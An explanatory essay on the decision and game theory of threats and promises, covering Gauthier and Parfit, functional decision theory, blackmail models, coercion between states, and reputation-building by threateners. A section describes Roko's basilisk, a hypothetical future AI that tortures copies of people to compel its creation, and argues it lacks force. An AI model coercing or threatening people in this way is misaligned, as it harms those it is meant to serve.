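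This argument doesn't extend to threats that Gauthier calls "apocalyptic". Carrying out such a threat would bring utter disaster on the threatener, outweighing everything that the policy had gained or could be expected to gain. A rational person can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it is very likely to work. A threat of suicidal nuclear retaliation seems to be a clear example. For the same reason, a rational Baron with only one victim can't sincerely make his threat, because his policy could never bring him more than 10.

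Gauthier admits that this leaves some gains out of reach. For example, someone who could be saved only by making an apocalyptic threat would be unable to make one. But he sees no account that avoids every such problem, because what looks best before a threat is made may look disastrous after it has failed. He also suggests that a policy of making threats may make sense only against people who are not fully rational, and that threats might be altogether irrational if everyone were fully rational.

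### Threat-fulfillers and a coconut

Parfit completed *Bombs and Coconuts* in 1994 as a reply to Gauthier's other writings, but its objections also bear on the argument from policies. He thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

Parfit's main case dates from 1984, when he imagined a world of transparent people who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. Everybody would believe him, so he could demand the largest share of anything that others needed his cooperation to produce. He could even enslave them by threatening to destroy them along with himself, as long as he left their lives worth living. Their best defense would be to become threat-ignorers, who ignore threats even when doing so is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller wouldn't threaten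 a threat-ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and would get nothing for it.

In the case Parfit calls "Your Fatal Threat", you and he are alone on a desert island. You are a threat-fulfiller with a bomb, which you use to try to make him your slave. He manages to turn himself into a threat-ignorer, which he reasonably expects to be best for him. But in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. He knows that you will do it if he refuses.

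Parfit uses this case to test three principles that Gauthier held or could retreat to. The principles differ in when the disposition must be beneficial.

**(A)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better.

Under this principle, Parfit should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted that conclusion. He later required that we still have reason to believe that the disposition was worth acquiring:

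It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

Parfit learns from your fatal threat that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, so he may now hand over the coconut. But he then supposes that the disposition once saved his life, perhaps by keeping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it has therefore made his life go better overall, and under (B) he should again let himself be blown up. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so he would soon be free if he gave in. He sees no reason to die for a disposition merely because it was useful in the past. Someone who has benefited from being trustworthy may seem to have a good reason to keep a promise, but Parfit thinks it makes little sense to feel similarly bound to carry out threats or to ignore them.

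Gauthier's test for policies is open to much the same objection. Under this test, the Baron who has collected from eleven victims should ruin himself over the twelfth because he would still be ahead overall. But he keeps the 110 he has collected whether or not he carries out the threat. If nobody will ever hear what he did, staying silent would leave him better off by 100.

**(C)** If we have reason to believe that having a disposition now makes our lives go better, it is rational to act on that disposition.

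This handles the coconut case, because ignoring threats has become disastrous. But it also undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps someone while he negotiates an agreement, but if he could later break it quickly and in secret, he would do better to lose that disposition just long enough to do so. (C) would then not require him to keep his word. In the harvest case, for example, the farmer will be in Florida before he needs anyone's trust again. Nor would (C) require the Baron to carry out a single failed threat, since his willingness to do so is useful only until the Countess refuses.

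Parfit also argues that (C) implies that too many acts are rational. He borrows a case from Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children one by one unless Parfit opens his safe. Giving in would also be dangerous, because the robber might kill them all to avoid being identified. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and has good reason to leave. Until the robber leaves, Parfit beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

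Taking the drug was clearly rational. Gauthier replied that the mad acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees him take the drug and already knows what it does. The mad acts now achieve nothing, but they still result from a disposition that is useful at the time, so (C) implies that they are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

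Parfit also questions whether the usefulness of Gauthier's view could show that it is true. Gauthier began with the standard theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent, and argued that people who accept this theory would do better to replace it with his own. Shelly Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory must be false, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory, but he conceded that beliefs about rationality could be useful and still false if, for example, a demon rewarded people for holding them. Parfit thinks Gauthier's theory may also be useful but false.

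The Countess may not care who is right, since she only needs to know what the Baron will do. Gauthier and Parfit both accept that he could benefit from being the kind of person who carries out threats. Their disagreement affects p only if his beliefs about rationality limit what he can intend. In his work on deterrence, Gauthier claimed that people can't form an intention to retaliate if they believe retaliating would be irrational. If so, a Baron who agrees with Parfit can't sincerely threaten her. Parfit says there are exceptions, such as the man who takes the drug, but allows that someone might need drugs or hypnosis to do what a believer in Gauthier's theory could do just by deciding to. Writing a program avoids this difficulty, because the program will carry out the threat whatever its author thinks about rationality.

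### Choosing the policy that others predict

In 1984 Parfit described another case, which writers on decision theory now call "Parfit's hitchhiker". He imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home. He can pay only once they arrive. By then paying would only make him worse off, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver leaves him there for the night. He can't get around this by deciding in advance to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do.

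Parfit concludes that being trustworthy would make him better off but would not make it rational to pay. Gauthier would say that it is rational to pay after a sincere promise, because someone who gets home and pays is better off than someone stuck in the desert.

Updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on LessWrong, also implies that he should pay, whether or not he promised to. An agent that follows it does whatever it would have chosen to commit itself to beforehand, even if it never made the commitment and has since learned that doing so will leave it worse off. He should still pay if the driver had only looked at him, predicted that he would pay and driven him home without a word.

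Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reaches the same result by slightly different reasoning. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares it with causal decision theory, which tells people to consider what might happen if they chose each option. Under the causal theory, Parfit would keep the money because he is already home. Under functional decision theory, he considers what would have happened if the theory recommended paying and if it recommended keeping the money. If the driver predicted his choice by working out what the theory recommends, a recommendation to keep the money would have left him in the desert.

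The driver doesn't have to be a very good judge. Suppose that getting home is worth $10,000 to the traveler, the reward is $1,000, and the driver predicts him correctly with probability a. A traveler who would pay gets home with probability a and gains $9,000 when he does. One who wouldn't pay gets home only if the driver makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − a, and then gains $10,000. Being the kind of traveler who pays is better if

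9,000a > 10,000(1 − a),

which means that a has to be above about 0.53.

The same reasoning can support carrying out a failed threat. Suppose that potential victims can predict what the Baron would do after a refusal. If more than 10 in 11 of them would pay a threatener who would follow through, then a policy of threatening and following through is worthwhile for the Baron, just as binding himself with a device would be. An updateless Baron then carries out his threat when someone refuses, although he has nothing left to gain. This conclusion is much closer to Gauthier's 1984 position than to his 1994 one.

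These theories usually recommend that the target of a threat refuse if the threatener chooses victims by predicting who will pay. In Schwarz's example, Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and blackmails him. If he refuses to pay and exposes the blackmail, both of them suffer, so once she has threatened him, he does better to pay. But she wouldn't threaten him if she could tell in advance that he would refuse, so functional decision theory recommends refusing.

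Schwarz calls this recommendation insane. Suppose you could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain never to face a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You have already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it, even if someone who refuses to pay would probably not have been blackmailed.

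Defenders of functional decision theory say that its followers end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. Among people who have already received a threat, those who follow causal decision theory do better, because they pay $1 and avoid ruin. People who follow functional decision theory may do better over a lifetime, because they receive fewer threats. But they would do badly in some surroundings, for example if someone set out to punish everyone who followed the theory.

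He also suggests discouraging blackmail by changing what people care about. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is his best choice under causal decision theory too. If Stormy knows this, she has the same reason to leave him alone.

The most useful reply concerns how the blackmailer makes mistakes. A commenter on Schwarz's post, writing as James, points out that some blackmailers may threaten people without first predicting how they will respond. Refusing does nothing to deter them, so functional decision theory recommends paying if the demand is small enough. To see how small, let u be the probability that the blackmailer would threaten you whatever you were going to do. If you are someone who pays, you receive the threat for certain and lose the demand. If you are someone who refuses, you receive it with probability u and then suffer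 the harm. Refusing is the better policy if

u × harm < demand.

If the harm is $100,000, you should refuse a demand for $99,000 unless u is above 99%, but refuse a demand for $1 only if u is below 1 in 100,000. So the theory doesn't require people to ruin themselves over $1 in ordinary situations. For the same reason, an updateless threat-ignorer would probably hand over the coconut, unless the bomb's owner almost never forgot whom he was dealing with, or giving in to small demands would bring many more.

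Schwarz accepts that the theory may recommend paying in some such cases. But if the blackmailer is reliable enough, it still recommends accepting ruin rather than paying $1, which he considers plainly wrong. Another defender, quoted by a commenter, argues that you can't be sure you are the real victim. You might be a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering to predict what you will do, in which case refusing would prevent the real threat. Schwarz answers that he is quite sure he is real. He also admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

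He also raises a more technical problem. The theory asks what would have happened if a mathematical function had given a different output. This is like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption of this kind, so the theory needs special rules for reasoning about it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply these rules and describe finding them as the main open question. What they intend is fairly clear in simple cases like the hitchhiker, but it may not be in others.

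### A threat from an agent that does not yet exist

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat that might come from a superintelligent AI system that nobody had yet built. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blog post, sets out the idea and the unusual assumptions behind it. The system would be benevolent, so it would be good for people to help create it as soon as possible. To encourage them, it would make copies of those who had known about the threat and failed to help, and torture the copies. The threat is supposed to work on people living now because they regard such a copy as themselves. ("Basilisk" is a term from science fiction for an idea or image that harms whoever encounters it.)

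By the time the system existed, people would already have helped or not. Torturing them couldn't change that, so under causal decision theory the system would have no reason to do it. Gauthier's 1994 account gives the same result, because the system would have made no threat and adopted no policy before it existed. Even if it had, carrying out this single failed threat would leave it worse off. Parfit's distinction doesn't justify carrying out the threat either. It can be rational to become a threat-fulfiller while there is still someone to persuade, but by the time this system could become one, there would be nobody left to persuade.

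Roko's argument therefore relied on timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that is closely related to the updateless and functional theories. Under it, the system could act on a commitment that would have been useful before it was built. But this doesn't make the torture rational. The hitchhiker should pay because the driver can distinguish travelers who will pay from those who won't. People living now can't read the code of a system that doesn't exist, and have no other way to tell whether it will punish anyone, so they will give the same amount of help whether or not it is going to torture the copies. A policy of carrying out the torture would then use the system's resources and gain it nothing, so an updateless system would have no reason to adopt it.

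Working out which decision theory the system will use lets people predict its behavior only if their conclusions would differ depending on which kind of system will actually be built. If they would expect punishment either way, a system that punishes nobody will get just as much help.

The assurance is no better, because somebody who gives all their money to the project cannot check that the system will spare them. It is just as easy to imagine a future system that punishes people for having helped to build a rival. Without evidence that one is more likely than the other, there is no reason to put p above q, so the threat has no force however terrible the torture would be. The harm is also doubtful, because many people, including the blogger, would not regard a copy made after their death as themselves.

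Yudkowsky banned discussion of the subject on LessWrong for about five years. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, he did this because the idea might distress people even if it was wrong, and because he feared that someone might find a version that worked. The post mentions that someone who accepts all of Roko's assumptions could still respond by committing in advance to ignore the threat. But people don't need that commitment if they have no reason to think that giving in would make them safer.

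## Why a threatener gains by keeping its promises

The force of a threat is (p − q) times the harm, so a threatener gains as much by lowering q by 0.1 as by raising p by 0.1. The Baron who would gain 5 from the scandal has trouble only with q, because he will talk even if the Countess pays. She therefore keeps her money, and he ends up with 5 and she with −100. If he could bind himself to stay silent after a payment, she would pay anything up to 100. That ability is worth up to 95 to him, and she also gains from it at any price below 100.

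Silence alone may not make paying worthwhile. Suppose the Baron would never reveal the affair once she had paid, but would come back every year for another 10. If she gives each year's payment 0.95 times the weight of the previous year's, the payments add up to 10 + 9.5 + 9.025 + … = 200. That is twice her loss from ruin, so she does better to refuse the first demand. Repeated demands have a long history. Cardinal Tommaso di Capua, who became head of the papal chancery in 1215, told one giver in a letter to be ready to come back with "fatter recompense".

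Schelling argues that assurances are harder to give when the threatener wants the target to act than when it wants the target to do nothing (*Arms and Influence*, 1966, quoted in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). A state that deters an attack is already holding its fire, but a state that orders another to move back a mile has to convince it that no demand for a second mile will follow. Schelling thought this would be hard unless the threatening state had a long record of keeping its word.

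### Power and restraint between states

Powerful states often fail to get their way by threats. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. These figures don't show that poor assurances caused the failures. A strong state may get its easier demands met without an open threat, which would leave mostly hard cases in the count.

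*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains the failures by the target's concern for its reputation. A weak state that gives in may look like an easy victim, so it has a reason to resist even a threat it believes, to discourage later demands. The stronger state could compensate with a side payment or a smaller demand, but Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that make this difficult. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the weak state may expect further demands whatever it does and so see nothing to gain by giving in.

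They also argue that a state likely to win a war is more willing to carry out its threat after a refusal, but also more willing to make another threat after the target has complied. Military power therefore raises both p and q, and theory alone cannot determine which will rise more.

To test this, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers. If the United States refused, China would put pressure on American forces in the region. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an agreement with Vietnam about other islands for five years or pressed Vietnam for more concessions. Participants then judged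 how likely China was to contest the American presence after a refusal and after a concession, and how firmly the United States should resist.

| Change in the story | Belief in the threat (0–4) | Belief in the assurance (0–4) | Resistance (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

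A threatener's power weakened its assurance but strengthened its threat by more, so people became less willing to resist. Keeping an agreement improved the threatener's assurance without weakening its threat, and made people about 13% less willing to resist.

The two credibility questions correspond closely to p and q. If one treats the five possible answers as evenly spaced probabilities from 0 to 1, p and q both averaged around 0.5, so the threat had almost no force to begin with. Chinese superiority added about 0.05 to p − q, and the kept agreement added about 0.08. The agreement therefore widened the gap about one and a half times as much as superiority did, and it also reduced resistance about one and a half times as much. The close match may be partly luck, since the answers were not really probabilities and the estimates have wide margins of error.

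The participants were members of the public reacting to a made-up story, and they had only one episode from which to judge China's record. They were also unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so greater power could still raise p considerably. Cebul and colleagues point out that if people already believe a state's threats, extra power may add little to the credibility of those threats while seriously weakening the state's assurances.

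### How a stronger threat can weaken the assurance

Pauly calls this trade-off the "assurance dilemma". He set it out earlier in an article on the Iranian nuclear negotiations, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). His book examines attempts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies.

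A threatener may attach the same punishment to more than one demand. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced pressure both to give up nuclear weapons and to end apartheid. Its leaders believed that conceding on weapons would bring no relief from economic sanctions, which would continue over apartheid. Pauly's remedy is to give each demand its own punishment. If the Baron wanted both money and the Countess's support at court, he could divide the letters into two bundles and return one bundle for each demand she met.

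A threatener may also have allies who want more than he does. In 1757 a French general let a British garrison leave Fort William Henry under agreed terms. His Native allies had traveled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, and they attacked the retreating columns. For his assurances to be credible, a threatener with such allies has to show that he can restrain or exclude them.

Compliance can give the threatener a new reason to punish. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq admitted only to weapons work it thought its opponents already knew about. A fuller confession might have revealed more wrongdoing and led to new demands. American and British officials dealt with this problem in Libya by sharing some of their intelligence with Muammar Qaddafi, so that he could see a confession would tell them little. Qaddafi gave up his weapons program in 2003, though American and British air power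 helped overthrow him eight years later.

Pauly finds that concessions followed improvements in assurance more closely than increases in threat. When American forces invaded Iraq and later captured Saddam Hussein, for example, Qaddafi responded by asking for more assurances. Iran fits the pattern less well, because it scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under a severe American threat, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly notes that the concession was partial and that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal when the threatened punishment is worse. The second point agrees with the formula, in which even a small gap between p and q gives a threat considerable force if the harm is large enough.

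He also suggests that a threatener who sends reassuring signals may seem to lack resolve. The survey about China is somewhat encouraging, because a record of restraint improved the assurance without clearly weakening the threat.

### Payments that keep a blackmailer quiet

A blackmailer who can't commit to silence may still stay silent if doing so remains profitable. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier 2002) analyzes a threatener who can carry out his threat only once and can't commit either to carrying it out after a refusal or to withholding it after a payment.

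*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, analyzes a game in which the victim chooses how much to pay in each period. The threatener then either carries out the threat, which ends the game, or waits for the next period. If it carries out the threat, the victim loses v and the threatener gets b, which may be negative.

For the ordinary Baron, b is −100, and he can extract nothing however long the game lasts, because he would still rather stay silent than ruin himself. For the Baron who would profit from the scandal, b is 5 and v is 100. Suppose first that the game lasts exactly three periods:

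1. In the third period he has nothing left to wait for, so he talks whether or not the Countess has paid. She therefore pays nothing.
2. In the second period he knows that she will pay nothing in the third. Waiting would only delay his gain of 5, so he talks whether or not she has paid, and again she pays nothing.
3. The same reasoning applies to the first period. She pays nothing and he talks at once.

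The argument works for any fixed number of periods. The threatener ends up with 5 and his target loses 100, although both would have preferred that she pay him, say, 50 to stay silent.

The result can change if no period is certain to be the last. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Suppose the Countess pays d in every period and the Baron expects her to continue. Just after a payment, he can gain b by talking, or he can wait for future payments worth δd + δ²d + δ³d + …, which add up to δd/(1 − δ). He stays silent if

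b ≤ δd/(1 − δ).

She is willing to pay if the whole series costs her no more than exposure, so d/(1 − δ) must be at most v. If δ is 0.9, he will stay silent for any payment above about 0.56 per period, and she will pay up to 10. (The slides put the minimum at 0.5 because they count the payment he has just received.) If she ever stops paying, he expects nothing more from her and talks, since 5 is better than nothing. Neither his threat nor his promise needs a commitment. But in another equilibrium, she never pays and he talks immediately.

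It therefore matters to the Countess which Baron keeps coming back. The ordinary Baron would stay silent after one payment anyway, so his later visits only cost her money. The Baron who would profit from the scandal stays silent because he expects to be paid again. A single payment of 50 wouldn't buy his silence, because he would then have nothing to wait for and could gain another 5 by talking.

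Schwarz and Sonin find the same advantage of regular payments in relations between states. Medieval cities sometimes made annual payments to stronger neighbors, and the Mongols collected regular tribute from lands they controlled with fairly small forces. Payments may also strengthen the recipient and so increase what it could gain from a war. In one of their examples, a state that receives tribute at a rate of c would gain 1 + c/(c + 1) per period from fighting. The tribute needed to keep the peace then rises over time but levels off at about 1.62. If both sides are risk-averse, however, the weaker one may prefer fighting early to making ever larger payments, and no peaceful arrangement may exist.

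They also find that the threatener may get very little. In their model, payments change continuously and the victim can reduce them slightly at any time. The threatener would rather accept a slightly smaller income than end it, so the payments fall until he is only just willing to accept them instead of carrying out his threat. In the slides, by contrast, the victim pays once per period, and any division of the gains is possible.

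### When a broken promise costs more than it earns

The same condition applies to a threatener who deals with many victims in turn. Suppose a device makes the Baron's threats credible, and each year he demands 10 from a new victim. A newspaper will pay him for letters only if it knows they are genuine, and a victim's payment proves that they are. Let g be his gain from selling the letters of a victim who has paid, after allowing for any harm to his own name.

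If he sells them and later victims find out, they will set q at 1 and refuse to pay. He would then stop making threats and lose his future income. With an income of d per year, he does better to keep his promise if

g ≤ δd/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + d).

If d is 10 and g is 30, he needs 10δ to be at least 30(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.75. At exactly that value his future income is worth 30 today. The more he could gain by breaking his promise, the more he has to care about the future:

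| Gain from breaking the promise, with an income of 10 per year | Smallest δ at which he keeps it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the Baron will still be in business next year. If he values a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment today but has a 20% chance of retiring first, δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a δ that low, he would sell the letters. Gauthier's farmer, who is about to move to Florida, has a δ of 0 and needs some other reason to keep his word.

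The condition assumes that every later victim hears of the breach and never forgives it. If δ is 0.9, the Baron's future income is worth 90, so he will keep his promise as long as at least a third of that income depends on victims who would hear that he had broken it. If everyone hears but trusts him again after three years, he loses only about 24 and would rather take the 30. A four-year boycott would cost him about 31, which is just enough to stop him.

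This reasoning can also support a threat. If the Baron had no device and a refusal would end his income unless he ruined himself, he would carry out the threat only if 100 was at most δd/(1 − δ). That requires δ to be at least 0.91. With these numbers, a Baron with a δ of 0.8 would keep his promises but not carry out his threats.

### Building a record

If everyone knows who the last victim will be, backward induction undoes these calculations, since the Baron has no reason to spare her.

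Reinhard Selten described the corresponding problem for threats in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. A competitor who stays out gets 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives both 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0. In the last town the chain will share, because it has nobody left to deter. By backward induction it shares in every town, every competitor enters, and the chain earns 40 in total.

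In practice, the chain might do much better by fighting anyone who enters the first 17 towns. If this deterred all 17 competitors, the chain would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them entered anyway, it would earn 41. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but thought deterrence was a more convincing description of how people reason.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty can explain why deterrence works. If competitors think there is even a small chance that a chain store enjoys fighting them, a chain that doesn't enjoy it can still gain by fighting early on to maintain that belief.

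The same idea applies to promises. Suppose the Baron has 20 victims, and each thinks there is a small probability h that he is honest, meaning that he never breaks a promise. The harm to a victim is 100, the demand is 10, and a dishonest Baron can sell a paying victim's letters for 30. This example ignores discounting and the Baron's cost of carrying out his threats. The last victim knows that only an honest Baron will spare her if she pays, so she pays if h is at least 0.1.

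If h is below 0.1 when a dishonest Baron deals with the second-to-last victim, he can't gain the last victim's trust by always keeping his promises. She would expect him to keep them whether he was honest or not, so she would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium, he keeps his promise to the second-to-last victim just often enough that, when he does, the last victim raises her estimate of h to 0.1. The total chance that the second-to-last victim is safe is then 10h. She also needs at least a 0.1 chance of safety to pay, so she pays if h is at least 0.01. By the same reasoning, the victim before her pays if h is at least 0.001.

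The required probability therefore falls by a factor of ten with each additional victim. If h is slightly above 1 in 1,000, the first 17 victims all pay and even a dishonest Baron spares them, so only the last three are in danger from him.

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a broader result about a patient player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. As long as the opponents think he might be committed to acting a certain way, he can do almost as well as if he could publicly bind himself to it. Each time he acts that way when they thought it unlikely, they become more confident that he is committed. For example, if a victim gave him less than a 10% chance of keeping his promise and he keeps it, the probability they assign to his being committed rises at least tenfold. If that probability starts at 1 in 1,000, this can happen at most three times.

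The argument works only if opponents can see how the Baron acts, but a victim who refuses to pay never finds out whether he would have kept his promise to spare her. Her refusal tests only his threat, so a Baron whom nobody trusts gets no chance to show that he is trustworthy. He can deal with this by asking for less at first, since a victim who thinks there is a 95% chance that he will betray her should still pay up to 5.

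### Promising restraint before a large gain in power

These models also assume that the player doesn't change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a promise that would have to survive an enormous change in the promiser's power. Some people have claimed that the United States could gain a decisive advantage over all other countries by developing AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest aren't certain this is possible, but they worry that other states might fear it enough to start a preventive war. The United States could reduce that danger by credibly promising not to threaten their survival. Its problem is similar to the Baron's, even though it would not be demanding payment. Other states have less reason to hold back if they expect to be attacked anyway.

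The gain from breaking a promise, g, might become huge while the loss from breaking it shrank. Other states normally punish a country that breaks its promises by refusing to cooperate with it later, but they might no longer be able to hurt a country with such an advantage. American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the United States had gained from it.

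Spending money now to show good intentions wouldn't help much. A government that planned to attack later would also be willing to pay, because it would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war. Patell and Guest think it would be more promising to put assets in escrow, so that the United States would lose them if it broke its word and recover them if it didn't. But the assets would have to be worth more than the country could gain by attacking.

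A government's good record under ordinary constraints may be weak evidence of what it would do without them, because leaders change and power can change what people want. The proposal that comes closest to a readable commitment is to build AI systems that either lack the relevant abilities or refuse to use them against other states. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how a system should behave. Other countries would then have to verify that the known systems follow this rule, that nobody has retrained them, that they wouldn't help build successors without the rule, and that no secret systems exist.

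Patell and Guest think the United States would find it hard to make a credible promise not to use a decisive advantage against other states if everyone was certain it would gain one. This becomes easier if other states are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it against them. For example, a state that gives each of these a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the overall danger at 1 in 8. A partly convincing promise that halves the last probability would reduce the danger to 1 in 16, which might be enough to make war look like the worse option.

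### What a record adds for someone who can read the code

If the Countess can read and fully understand the whole program that will decide what happens to her letters, and knows that nobody can change it, the threatener's record gives her no further evidence about what he will do. A program that has kept 100 promises may contain a line that makes it break the next one. A program that is certain to spare her may have replaced one that broke every promise.

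A target who can read the threatener's source code may still need to know its record of keeping promises if the program uses that record as an input. For example, if the program spares people only as long as it has never broken a promise, she has to find out whether it has broken one. She then needs the record to work out what the code will do, not to judge whether she can trust it.

This matters for promises the Baron has already made to other people. If a new victim can read exactly how he will treat her, his betrayal of someone else gives her no reason to refuse. His income no longer depends on keeping the old promise, so the right-hand side of the condition falls to 0, and any gain is enough to make him break it unless he has some other reason to keep it.

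One possible reason a threatener gains by keeping his promises is that his victims read his code imperfectly. Suppose the Countess concludes from his code that the odds are 9 to 1 that he will spare her. She then puts q, the probability that he will betray her, at 0.1 and would pay up to 90. Later she learns that he has betrayed someone else, which she considers ten times as likely if his program would betray her as if it would spare her. The odds fall to 0.9 to 1, q rises to about 0.53, and the most she would pay falls to about 47. If she had concluded from his code that the odds were 999 to 1, the same news would raise q only to about 0.01, and she would still pay up to 99.

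A bad record therefore matters less as reading becomes more reliable, or if the Baron asks for little, since she would pay 10 in either case. But she may learn things about him from the record that even a perfect reading of the program would not show, such as whether he tends to keep a second set of letters. The record is useful only if it includes promises he could have gained a lot by breaking, because somebody who has always repaid small loans may still fail to repay a large one.

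The Baron may also deal with people who can't read his code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the effect on other observers can influence both sides when they expect more threats in the future. Let w be the share of his future income that comes from people who can't read the program but will hear about a breach. He keeps an old promise if

g ≤ wδd/(1 − δ).

If g is 30, d is 10 and δ is 0.9, w must be at least one third. The threatener can have a good reason to keep his word even to someone who reads code perfectly, because others will hear how he treated her. That reason disappears if everyone learns to read programs, or if he can break the promise without the others finding out.

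The remaining reason is that a rule of keeping promises may be part of the code that people read. A program that keeps every promise it has ever made can't break an old one and remain that kind of program. But the Baron could write a narrower rule that keeps all promises made from today on and ignores earlier ones. The Countess would be just as safe with the narrower rule, so he would lose nothing with her by using it. If she can verify that nobody can change the code, she has no reason to worry that he will make another exception later.

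The general rule does better if the Baron has to choose his program before making any promises and can't change it later. Every victim then reads the same code. If it contained an exception that let him betray one of them after she paid, she would see it and refuse to pay. He keeps his promise to her because he could not have collected her payment with a program that would break it, whatever later victims think of him. An updateless Baron would keep it for the same reason even if he could rewrite his code, provided she could predict this when she paid.

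None of this protects a victim who paid the threatener before anyone could read his code and relied only on his word. If he later becomes fully readable, new victims can verify that he will spare them, whatever he does to her. Unless he is generally disposed to keep his word, she is safe only if enough of his future income still comes from people who judge him by his record.

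## When the threatener is known to break its word

The Baron can break his word by sparing someone who refused him or by harming someone who paid. The Countess lowers her estimate of p if she hears that he has let refusals go unpunished, and raises her estimate of q if she hears that he has exposed people who paid. The two kinds of breach weaken his next threat equally. A Baron who punishes only 60% of refusals and never betrays a payer makes threats with a force of 60, and so does one who punishes every refusal but betrays 40% of payers. If he punishes only 60% of refusals and also betrays 40% of payers, p − q is 0.2 and the force is 20.

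The Baron can't collect money if he exposes everyone or if he exposes nobody, because in both cases paying makes no difference to what happens to the Countess. A single betrayal can put him in the first position. Suppose she thinks a scandal would ruin him, so she puts the probability that he will expose her at 0.3 if she refuses to pay (p) and 0 if she pays (q). She then hears that he exposed a man who had paid him and enjoyed the uproar. If she now raises both probabilities to 0.9, she fears him far more, but he can no longer get any money from her.

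Demanding more from someone who has already paid also breaks the assurance. Suppose the Baron punishes every refusal and, after each payment, has a 50% chance of demanding the same amount again. If the Countess plans to refuse the second demand, paying now still leaves her with a 50% chance of ruin, so she should pay at most 50. If she plans to keep paying, she will pay twice on average, so each payment again has to be below 50.

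Broken promises of other kinds matter only as evidence about p or q. Suppose the Baron fails to pay a gambling debt. If unpaid gambling debts are equally common among blackmailers who spare their victims and those who betray them, the Countess has learned nothing useful. If they are twice as common among those who betray them, she should raise an estimate of 0.1 for q to about 0.18, which lowers the most she would pay from 90 to 82 if p is 1.

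### Estimating q from a bad record

Suppose the Baron punishes every refusal, so p is 1, but has exposed 3 of the 8 people who paid him. To estimate q, the Countess could assume that he betrays payers at some fixed rate, and that before she heard about these eight, every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely to her. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The rules of probability then give

q = (betrayals + 1) / (payers + 2) = 4/10 = 0.4.

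This Baron can demand almost 60, compared with almost 100 if he were certain to keep his word, so the Countess should still pay 10.

| People he betrayed after they paid | Estimate of q | Limit on his demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.4 | 60 |
| No record | 0.5 | 50 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.7 | 30 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.9 | 10 |

A reputation for breaking his word therefore limits how much the threatener can demand long before it stops him from collecting anything. Even after eight betrayals in a row, he could collect 9. He also does better with a record of three betrayals in eight than with no record, because someone without one might betray everybody.

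These results depend on the harm being ten times the demand and on p being 1. If p were 0.5, the same record would leave a force of only 10, and the Countess would refuse to pay 10. The estimate also assumes that she hears about every betrayal, that the Baron treats all payers alike, and that she cares only about her average loss. Someone who would rather be ruined than give money to a known cheat will refuse whatever the numbers are.

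### A model of ransomware

Criminals who use ransomware make promises to thousands of strangers. The software encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals offer the key needed to read them in exchange for a ransom. Many now also copy the files and promise to delete the copies if the victim pays, and some steal files without encrypting them.

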